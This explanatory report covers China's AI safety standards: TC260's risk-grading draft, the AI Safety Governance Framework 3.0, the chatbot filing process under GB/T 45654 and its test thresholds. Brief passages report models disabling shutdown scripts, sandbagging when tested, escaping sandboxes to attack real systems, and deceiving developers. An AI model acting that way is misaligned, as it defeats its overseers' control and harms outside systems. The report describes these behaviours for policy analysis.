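The text is not binding, but it is demanding. It advises organisations to name a person with primary responsibility for an application's safety, plan for an emergency shutdown and retest the application every year. Where an application could hurt people, it encourages organisations to arrange in advance for humanitarian help to victims of serious accidents, without waiting to establish who was at fault.

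### What companies gain from drafting

Companies that help write a standard learn early what regulators and customers may later expect of them. In the January draft, every organisation that builds or runs an AI application has its safety capabilities rated, and the rating must be at least as high as the application's risk grade. An organisation that falls short has to improve or be replaced. Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Engine, which supply AI services to other businesses, could lose customers if they receive a low rating. Both firms are among the drafters, so they can prepare for the ratings and argue for criteria they can meet.

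Companies can also object during drafting, before a requirement becomes fixed. SESEC reports that the plan for a mandatory standard on agents caused a debate. Critics pointed out that the meaning of "agent" was still unclear and that the technology was immature, and some feared that binding rules would hold back innovation. The definition determines which products must have an emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Participants in the work on companion chatbots debated how finely to classify the services and how to let users delete what a chatbot remembers about them. SESEC does not identify who took which side, so these debates are evidence that members can raise objections, but not that companies' objections succeed.

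Some participants may also earn money from the finished standards. China Briefing (2026), a publication for foreign investors, reports that intermediaries charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a generative AI service for filing. It expects a grading standard to create more demand for testing and certification. That would benefit specialist firms and could benefit public institutes that both write standards and test products.

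### A draft standard for grading AI applications

TC260's secretariat released a draft national standard for sorting AI applications by risk on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). The draft corresponds to the first of TC260's priorities for the year. Developers and operators would use it to grade their own applications.

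They would begin by describing the application in three respects, according to China Briefing:

- the setting in which people use it, such as finance, healthcare or education
- its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
- how capable and autonomous the system is

They would then judge how likely each risk is and how serious the harm would be. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. Each risk would be rated at one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The highest rating would determine the application's overall grade. For example, if a hospital's AI system posed a low risk of leaking data but a major risk of giving patients the wrong dose of a drug, the whole application would count as a major risk. Operators would also have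 to reassess an application over time.

The effects of a high grade would come from other documents, and the grade would not by itself lead to a ban or a fine. Under the January draft guide, the grade determines how mature each developer's and operator's safety capabilities must be and helps determine which safety measures the application needs. That guide used the same five levels six months before TC260 released the grading method for comment.

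China Briefing suggests that regulators might later require stricter filing, assessment or licensing for products with higher grades, and that state-owned companies might include the standard in their tenders before any law makes it compulsory. Other recommended standards have gained force in similar ways. If stricter duties do follow, self-grading will become a weakness, because a developer could avoid them by giving its own product a low grade.

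The deadline for comments on the draft is probably 13 September 2026, although China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* (2026) both give the year as 2027. The 2026 date falls exactly 60 days after the draft's release, and TC260 allowed about 60 days for comments on the generative AI standard in 2024. A 2027 deadline would leave the draft open for 14 months, which China Briefing takes as a sign that TC260 expects a great deal of input from industry. If the correct year is 2026, the comment period has already closed.

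### An ethics guide that creates no new rules

TC260-005, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, is one of TC260's practice guides. The committee released it on 19 May 2026 at a conference on internet conduct in Nanning. Its official description is a "principle-based and reference technical document" (World Internet Conference, 2026).

The guidelines create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). They collect existing legal principles and common industry practices in one place for companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. SESEC's summary puts national interest and social order first and individual well-being second. The guidelines cover subjects including biased algorithms, unfair pricing by algorithm and the protection of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

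TC260's official interpretation (2026) lists nine principles, including respect for life, fairness, privacy and human control, and gives separate advice to three groups. Developers should not focus only on performance metrics and should keep their systems traceable. Service providers should let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and prepare to intervene in an emergency. Users should obey the law and use AI sensibly. The interpretation refers readers to existing laws on personal information and intellectual property.

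The guidelines could still affect how officials judge a company, because the interpretation describes them as a reference for regulators and outside testing bodies. TC260 has also turned such a document into a draft national standard before, releasing one on generative AI less than three months after it issued TC260-003 on the same subject. Doing the same with TC260-005 looks harder, because it is much less clear how to check whether an application promotes human well-being than whether a service lets users opt out.

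### Standards bodies tied to MIIT

MIIT has its own ways of setting AI standards, and some of its work overlaps with TC260's. In 2024 it issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards together with the CAC and other agencies, which CSET has translated. Several bodies share the work:

| Body | Tie to government | Main subject in AI |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, through WG9 | Committee of the Standardization Administration; the CAC guides its AI work | Safety of AI models, applications and agents |
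| TC260, through WG8 | The same | Data security and personal information, including in AI services |
| SC42 | Subcommittee in the same national standards system | General AI standards |
| MIIT's AI standardisation committee | MIIT | Industry standards for AI |
| China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) | Association that drafts industry standards in MIIT's field | Telecoms networks, including AI security in them |
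| CESI | Institute under MIIT | Technical and secretarial support across several of these subjects |

SC42 is the main national committee for AI standards that are not specifically about security. It held an "AI Standard Week" in Beijing in July 2025 and its plenary meeting on 8 July of that week, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a presentation on China's progress and next steps, is dated the same day. So CESI works on general AI standards as well as TC260's safety work.

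CCSA, which covers telecoms, hosted a meeting on information security in August 2025 for specialists from China, Japan and South Korea, according to its newsletter (CCSA, 2026). A researcher from CAICT chaired it, and the Chinese participants presented papers on the AI safety governance framework and on AI security in settings such as power grids.

MIIT's industry standards overlap more directly with WG9's work. In March 2026 the ministry asked for comments on 121 proposed industry standards, according to National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). One covers the security of applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

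The ministry can also propose mandatory national standards. On 2 December 2026 it announced nine projects to write or revise such standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoid robots (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). It gave the public seven days, from 3 to 9 December, to object.

The division of responsibility is therefore clearer for some products than for others. MIIT is responsible for standards on a humanoid robot's wiring and WG9 for those on a chatbot's effect on its users, but several bodies write standards for AI agents. An agent's developer may have to follow WG9's mandatory standard on agent applications, WG8's standard on the data that agents process and MIIT's industry standard on the protocol that connects the agent to its tools.

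## What does the AI Safety Governance Framework ask, and of whom?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the TC260 committee's general guide to what can go wrong with AI and what each party should do about it, while most of the committee's documents deal with one product or procedure. Most of the framework's advice is for companies that build and run AI systems, though no agency can fine a company merely for ignoring it. The rest is for government agencies, industry associations and users.

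TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

### Five principles

TC260 begins version 3.0 with five principles:

1. Leave room for innovation and mistakes, for instance through regulatory "sandboxes" (supervised trials with limited risk), but act promptly against threats to the public, national security or human survival.
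2. Match safety measures to the level of risk, and keep adjusting them as the technology changes.
3. Combine technical measures with good management, and make clear what developers, service providers and users are each responsible for.
4. Cooperate with other countries, including through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.
5. Promote trustworthy uses of AI and prevent loss of control, especially over agents.

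An official could cite this part of the framework to support either leniency or strictness. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", but it also calls preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal.

The fifth principle ends by calling for AI to be kept under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

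### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the models, algorithms, data and computing systems, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent medical facts. Application risks arise when people make mistakes in using AI or abuse it, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's network. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, such as hospitals needing far fewer staff because of AI. They also include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

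The inherent risks include familiar problems such as false outputs, biased algorithms and poisoned training data, as well as misbehaviour by the model itself. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. In other cases, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems.

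TC260 criticises closed and open-weight models for different reasons. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Users of an open-weight model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy already downloaded.

Some of the inherent risks TC260 lists are political, such as the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This danger comes from trade disputes rather than defects in a model, but developers can prepare for it by finding other suppliers.

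The framework's application risks include separate categories for agents and for "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. It lists four risks for agents: an agent may have too many permissions, misunderstand its task, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false or sensitive information in its memory. In embodied AI, a single fault could spread through a group of machines, such as the robots in a warehouse.

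### Measures and appendices

The technical measures follow the same three classes, so each type of risk has matching countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this pairing as the core of version 2.0. In that version, TC260 proposed that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. It also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

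Version 3.0 groups its governance measures under five headings: overall policy design, the capacity to govern AI, sandboxes, safety management and building consensus. These are mostly tasks for the state and institutions, unlike the technical measures, which are mostly for engineers.

Three appendices add detail. One explains how to grade a risk. Version 3.0 bases the grade on how capable the system is and on where and how widely people use it. Another sets out basic principles for trustworthy AI. In version 2.0, that appendix put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The longest, on managing risks from agents, takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the whole chapter on technical measures.

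### Who has to do what

Version 1.0 listed guidelines separately for each type of stakeholder. In version 2.0, TC260 arranged the advice by stage of an AI system's life, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* presents as a way to leave fewer gaps. Version 3.0 has four stages: developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. At least three sets of advice therefore apply to a company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot.

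The table takes its examples of duties from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) because its lists show more plainly than later ones how the work divides between roles. The last column matches these duties with risks from version 3.0, based on who is best placed to prevent each risk. TC260 does not assign those risks to roles.

| Role | Duties in version 1.0 | Related risks in version 3.0 |
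|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Test models regularly and report the results; check for bias; be able to return to an earlier version | Training data of unknown origin; unscreened synthetic data; safety training that does not work |
| Service providers | Publish what the system can and cannot do; monitor risks; report incidents and vulnerabilities | Agents with excessive permissions; improper collection of personal information; unsafe plugins |
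| Users | Read the terms of service; avoid entering sensitive information; in important sectors, keep human oversight and a way to work without AI | Emotional dependence on robots; confusion over who is responsible for an accident |

Some of these duties are easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can ask a developer for a test report or read a provider's description of its product, but nobody can easily check whether a user has read the terms of service.

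The state broadcaster CCTV summarised the wider division of work when version 3.0 came out. Government departments improve the rules, standards and monitoring. Companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into a product from design to withdrawal. CCTV then listed industry self-discipline, public oversight and international cooperation.

TC260 also lists government supervision before self-discipline and public oversight. It does not say the order is a ranking, but only government agencies can punish anyone, and nothing in the framework suggests that self-discipline could replace them. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write version 3.0, told CCTV that assessment should combine companies' own checks, third-party verification, and re-examination and spot checks by regulators.

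Industry associations have a supporting role. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, said they could publish case studies, pass on warnings about incidents and bring customers and security firms together to write association standards. Some of these standards could later become industry or national ones. The public's oversight role is much vaguer, and CCTV gave no example of how people should carry it out.

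Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, told CCTV that China still lacked regular, professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. His centre helped write the framework, which makes the admission more credible. The framework advises companies to test for these problems, but they may have no settled method for doing so.

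### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework's three versions in a CCTV interview, which China Daily excerpted as *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He says that version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents. His account is slightly oversimplified, because version 1.0 already described one way humans could lose control of AI.

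In that first version, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. According to The Straits Times, version 2.0 added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. The CAC's website later carried an expert interpretation that mentioned threats to human survival.

Version 3.0 presents loss of human control as a more immediate problem. TC260 still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it now also lists deception and resistance to shutdown as inherent risks, citing reports of what models have already done. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. Developers can test for deception or resistance to shutdown today, which was hardly possible with the distant scenario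 in version 1.0.

Agents prompted the biggest changes to the framework. Version 3.0 lists agents and embodied AI separately because, Wen argues, actions in cyberspace now affect the physical world, whereas earlier technology mostly carried information about the physical world into cyberspace.

TC260 also expanded its treatment of cyberattacks. In version 1.0, it warned that people could use AI to automate them. In version 3.0, it describes three dangers: attackers with little skill can give orders in ordinary language, defences based on fixed rules fall behind, and an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to. In the last case there may be no criminal to catch, so much of the responsibility for prevention falls on whoever built the agent and gave it access.

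Version 2.0 made open-weight models a major subject, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposed was to assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

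Version 3.0 goes further. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a CCTV interviewer said it draws "red lines" by listing what people must not do when they download and use open models. Those prohibitions matter most where a law already forbids the conduct or a regulator later adopts them.

### What a non-binding framework does

Nobody has to follow the framework, but regulators could use it to judge companies, and standards committees could turn its advice into more precise requirements.

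Wen makes the first argument, calling version 3.0 a "ruler" that regulators can use to assess companies. He adds that companies that follow it will win more trust from their users. Use by regulators is plausible because the CAC guides TC260's work on the framework and also regulates public AI services. But Wen offers no case in which a regulator has used any version this way, and many of the principles are too general to show whether a company has met them.

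There is better evidence for the second. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260's plan for such standards came out only four months after version 1.0, but the record since then is mixed:

| Subject in the framework | What followed | Did the framework come first? |
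|---|---|---|
| Grading AI risks | Draft national standard, July 2026 | Yes, version 2.0 set out the system |
| Emergency response | Practice guide, September 2025 | Yes, by a year |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 | No, the 2023 rules on deepfakes already required some labels |
| Safety of agents | Practice guide, July 2026; mandatory standard being drafted | No, both projects began before version 3.0 |
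| Knowledge useful for weapons | No dedicated standard among WG9's 2026 priorities | Not applicable |
| Loss of human control | Some relevant work on agents, but no dedicated standard among WG9's 2026 priorities | Not applicable |

Risk grading is the clearest success. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. The draft took another ten months and is still not final.

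Labelling is weaker evidence, although Sheehan and Singer cite it as an early result of the process. The framework may have helped to organise the work, but the government had already decided it wanted labels. Similarly, TC260 released a draft of the national standard for generative AI services four months before version 1.0 of the framework. In both cases the committee was collecting work already under way. The same is true of agents, because the agencies' joint opinions and TC260's practice guide both came out before version 3.0.

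Frontier risks have moved more slowly from the framework into standards. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), reported that plans for technical standards already included these risks in early 2025. It also reported that the first national standards on AI security, released later that year, still focused on current harms.

One explanation is that a testable requirement is much easier to write for a label than for a model's willingness to deceive its developers. Another is that the authorities consider other harms more urgent. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two, but official statements give some evidence about the second.

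### How officials rank frontier risks

In the 2025 edition of its AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT accepted that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But it ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

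Four specialists from CAICT, the AI industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. It therefore reflects the views of people close to the industry ministry and the police, which the CAC may not share.

The CAC sounded more worried in September 2026. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five challenges at a press conference on 1 September, as reported in 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026):

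1. technical weaknesses that make AI unreliable
2. sudden gains in capability, which make cyberattacks easier and create a risk of "extreme loss of control"
3. agents with extensive access to users' computers
4. misuse, including harmful content and risks in biology and genetics, together with job losses
5. "technological hegemony" by certain countries

Wang did not say that the order was a ranking. But she called for a high degree of vigilance about extreme loss of control because, she said, several large technology companies had recently disclosed that agents bypassed sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real systems outside. CAICT wrote its report before those incidents, so the difference between the two may reflect new evidence as much as a disagreement between institutions.

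On biology, she said only that AI made it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, and that researchers might cross ethical lines. She did not mention biological weapons, which TC260 had covered in version 2.0 a year earlier. The CAC's public list of AI risks also includes, under her fifth heading, export controls and what she called false test reports that smear other countries' models.

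State Security Minister Chen Yixin made a similar point on 13 September, the day before version 3.0 came out. He wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Chinese models pose risks too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

Emergency plans are a more practical measure of official priorities. In 2024 the head of the CAC promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China. In September 2025, the same month as version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to AI safety incidents. The guide sorts incidents by type and severity to help organisations decide how to respond, but AI Safety in China found that it barely mentions frontier risks. It would offer little specific guidance to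 a company whose model broke out of a test environment.

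## How do recommended standards decide whether a chatbot can launch?

The CAC requires a filing before a public chatbot can launch. Officials can test the service and withhold a filing number until they are satisfied. The main technical standard they use is GB/T 45654-2025. It is only a recommended standard, but it is binding in practice because applicants must submit a safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and the standard describes how to prepare all three.

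### Which services have to file

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providing a model through an API, which lets other software use it, also counts.

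Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", whereas the April 2023 draft had required a security assessment from every public provider (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures do not define the phrase. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that in practice it covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in spring 2024.

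Providers have other duties under the Measures:

- They must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.
- They must keep prohibited content out of their services, act against discrimination and label generated images and video.
- They must sign agreements with registered users, protect what users type and take steps to stop children from becoming addicted.
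- When they find illegal content, they must remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

Article 19 gives the CAC and other departments broad inspection powers. A provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, but the Measures do not define "necessary". Inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

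None of these articles mentions GB/T 45654. For the security assessment, Article 17 refers only to "relevant state provisions".

### Two kinds of filing, and registration

Algorithm filing began in March 2022, before the Interim Measures, with the rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules gave companies ten working days after launch to file. The deep synthesis rules later extended filing to tools that generate content. They require both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies the technology to file, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

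The CAC then set up a separate filing procedure for generative AI services. Lawyers told Bit Wise that algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the new procedure was much harder and could involve several rounds of testing. Applications that use a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler procedure called registration.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
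|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Providers of recommendation or deep synthesis algorithms that can influence public opinion | Providers that run their own model for the public | Providers whose application calls a filed model |
| Where to apply | National online system | Provincial CAC office, which passes the application to the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Main documents | Letter of commitment, account of safety management, self-assessment, text for publication | Filing form, safety assessment report, rules for labelling data, keyword list, test questions | Similar documents, but no safety assessment report |
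| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

A public chatbot often needs both kinds of filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing", in which a product's traditional algorithms go through one procedure and its generative AI goes through the other.

Whether a company needs a full filing or only registration depends mainly on who runs the model. A company whose homework helper sends pupils' questions to Alibaba's filed Qwen service can usually register the application. If the company instead downloads Qwen, trains it further on textbooks and runs it on its own servers, it probably needs a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for the consultancy AppInChina. AppInChina sells help with filing, so it has a reason to describe the duty broadly, but the CAC also limits registration to applications that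 directly call a filed model.

### From self-assessment to listing

The city of Guangzhou describes the procedure in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. A full filing has six steps:

1. The provider contacts the provincial CAC office and receives the filing form.
2. It tests its own service, writes the safety assessment report and prepares the other documents.
3. It submits the documents along with test accounts for officials.
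4. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the provider corrects its documents or adjusts the model and submits them again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. If it rejects the application, the provider has to start a new filing.
6. If the national CAC approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list.

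Applicants provide two kinds of test account, one with the service's extra content filters on and one with them off, so officials can see whether the model itself behaves acceptably or a filter is catching its bad answers. According to Sabio, delays often occur because the safety report describes a control that is missing or ineffective in the test version.

The division of work between the two levels may vary. In 2024, some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing, but they could not identify the testers.

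Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that reviews typically take two to five months for new models and two to three months for applications built on existing ones. Beijing has tried to speed up reviews, and its officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

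Once the service is live, the provider must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The provider must also update the filing after some later changes. Apple Intelligence, which had completed filing in July 2026, went through the process again for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline on the financial news site Yicai.

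New versions of a model are much harder to trace. Qian found that the public records list models by family, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to only one filed service. Under GB/T 45654, providers should repeat their internal safety assessment after important updates, but outsiders cannot tell from the records whether officials tested the version that people now use.

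### What GB/T 45654 requires

The standard covers the data used to train a model, the model's answers and the service built around it. The table lists its main numerical thresholds, as translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Most come from Appendix B, which the drafters marked "for reference", so they are advisory even for companies that adopt the voluntary standard.

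| Subject | Threshold | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images; at least 96% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type of data; at least 98% acceptable | Appendix B |
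| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, with weekly updates | Appendix B |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, with monthly updates | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with monthly updates | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with monthly updates | Appendix B |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | Main text; sample sizes in Appendix B |
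| Correct refusals | At least 95% | Appendix B |
| Wrongful refusals | No more than 5% | Appendix B |

The provider samples each data source twice, before and after collecting from it, and then filters all the data before training. It needs several sources for each language and each type of data. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard sets no ratio. It must also keep records of what it collected and avoid collecting from websites that forbid automated collection.

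The keyword list has to cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight under "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the provider can choose how to distribute the other 7,500 required keywords.

General test questions have to cover all 31 risks in the standard, with at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. In safety-related labelling, workers mark data used to teach the model safer answers, and at least one reviewer has to approve each item.

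Providers must test a model on questions it should answer as well as questions it should refuse, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. The provider of a specialised model can leave out subjects outside the model's field, but must then include them among the questions the model should refuse.

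The standard requires at least 2,000 questions, but ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some companies use between 20,000 and 70,000. The published minimum may therefore understate how much work a company has to do.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot and tests it on the smallest samples in the standard. If it draws four separate samples, the chatbot has to answer or refuse 2,600 questions:

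| Test | Questions | Passes needed | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, checked by people | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| General questions, checked by software | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | 285 | 15 |

If human reviewers find 101 unacceptable answers in the first sample, the model fails the output assessment even if it gets everything else right. The standard sets no penalty for failing, but the company would usually retrain or adjust the model and test it again before applying. If officials discovered the problem during the filing, they could send the application back.

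The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter removes or changes them. In practice, a company needs a safety margin, because a model that gives unacceptable answers to exactly 10% of questions would, by chance, fail nearly half of random 1,000-question tests. At a rate of 8%, it would fail about one test in a hundred.

The pass rate is also an overall figure, with no separate minimum for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 general questions concern terrorism, about 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. The model could get all 25 wrong and still be allowed 75 more failures. Similarly, if 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse concern terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300, which is below the limit of 15 failures. A model could therefore meet the numerical thresholds while failing every terrorism question, although officials testing it themselves would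 probably object.

### The 31 risks, and what they leave out

CSET's translation lists the risks in five groups:

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of the state; threats to national security or the country's image; separatism and social instability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity and pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
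| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property; unethical business conduct; disclosure of trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
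| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine or finance | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user |

No category specifically covers help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The list also leaves out models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist shutdown. Some broad categories could cover part of this, since instructions for a bomb, for example, might count as content that the law prohibits. But a provider can satisfy the standard without writing any questions about how to make a dangerous virus.

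A 90% pass rate would also be a poor safeguard against such risks. A company might tolerate an occasional biased answer while it improves its model, but one accurate set of instructions for a biological weapon could cause a disaster. Testing for that danger would need a much stricter limit and experts who could judge whether the instructions would work.

Outside its list of 31 risks, the standard also requires providers to check the model for backdoors and monitor user input for attacks. These measures mainly protect the service from attackers and do little to protect the public from what a highly capable model could do. ChinaTalk reports that regulators showed little reaction when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of weapons misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

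### From TC260-003 to a national standard

Until GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025, providers relied on its February 2024 predecessor, TC260-003. The opening of AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that TC260-003 already covered training data, models and safety measures.

TC260-003 presented its assessment rules as requirements, whereas GB/T 45654 now has "reference methods" in an appendix. The appendix is still detailed, specifying for each item which records to examine, how large a sample to take and what result counts as a pass. A provider can use it as a manual for its own safety report, and an official or outside tester can follow the same steps.

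The supply chain requirements also changed. TC260-003 required an assessment of the hardware and software behind a model, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). GB/T 45654 has no such clause, although it requires regular security audits of code, development frameworks and other components. A developer that depends on foreign chips therefore no longer has to address that dependence to meet the main safety standard.

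### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration has recently grown faster:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
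| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In the first ten months of 2026, the number of filed services rose by about two thirds, while the number of registered applications more than doubled. This suggests that more companies are building on existing models. These figures do not show how hard the tests are, because the CAC publishes successful submissions but not failed or abandoned ones.

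ChinaTalk gives a much larger figure of more than 6,000 "approved companies", but these are records, not companies, and they come from both the generative AI list and the older list of deep synthesis algorithms. Qian used more than 6,000 such records, dating up to November 2025. At the end of that year, there were only 1,183 filed services and registered applications combined, so at least 4,800 of the records must have been algorithm filings.

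One company can also have many records. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 records in April 2025, of which 3,234 were for deep synthesis algorithms. They belonged to about 2,000 companies, after accounting for subsidiaries. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 and DeepSeek had three, so the number of records is a poor measure of how advanced a company's models are.

### The market for filing help

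Many small companies pay someone else to prepare their application. A ChinaTalk writer, posing as a student start-up that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen, contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. Prices for a full filing went up to 80,000 yuan. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days and estimated about four months for the CAC's review. It offered a full refund if the application failed, while some others offered to keep revising the documents.

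These sellers mainly handle paperwork. The seller that offered a refund left customers to improve the model themselves. Sellers also have an interest in making the process sound difficult, and one warned that applications in some industries could exceed 500 pages.

Larger firms also sell technical services. RealAI tests models against deliberate attacks, filters content and monitors products after launch. BotSmart checks "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to assess other models' answers. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase offer similar services. The developer Zhipu AI has said it uses NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities, which the 31 risks do not cover.

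Some of these firms helped write the standard that creates demand for their services. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654 lists RealAI, Baidu and a NetEase subsidiary among the standard's drafters.

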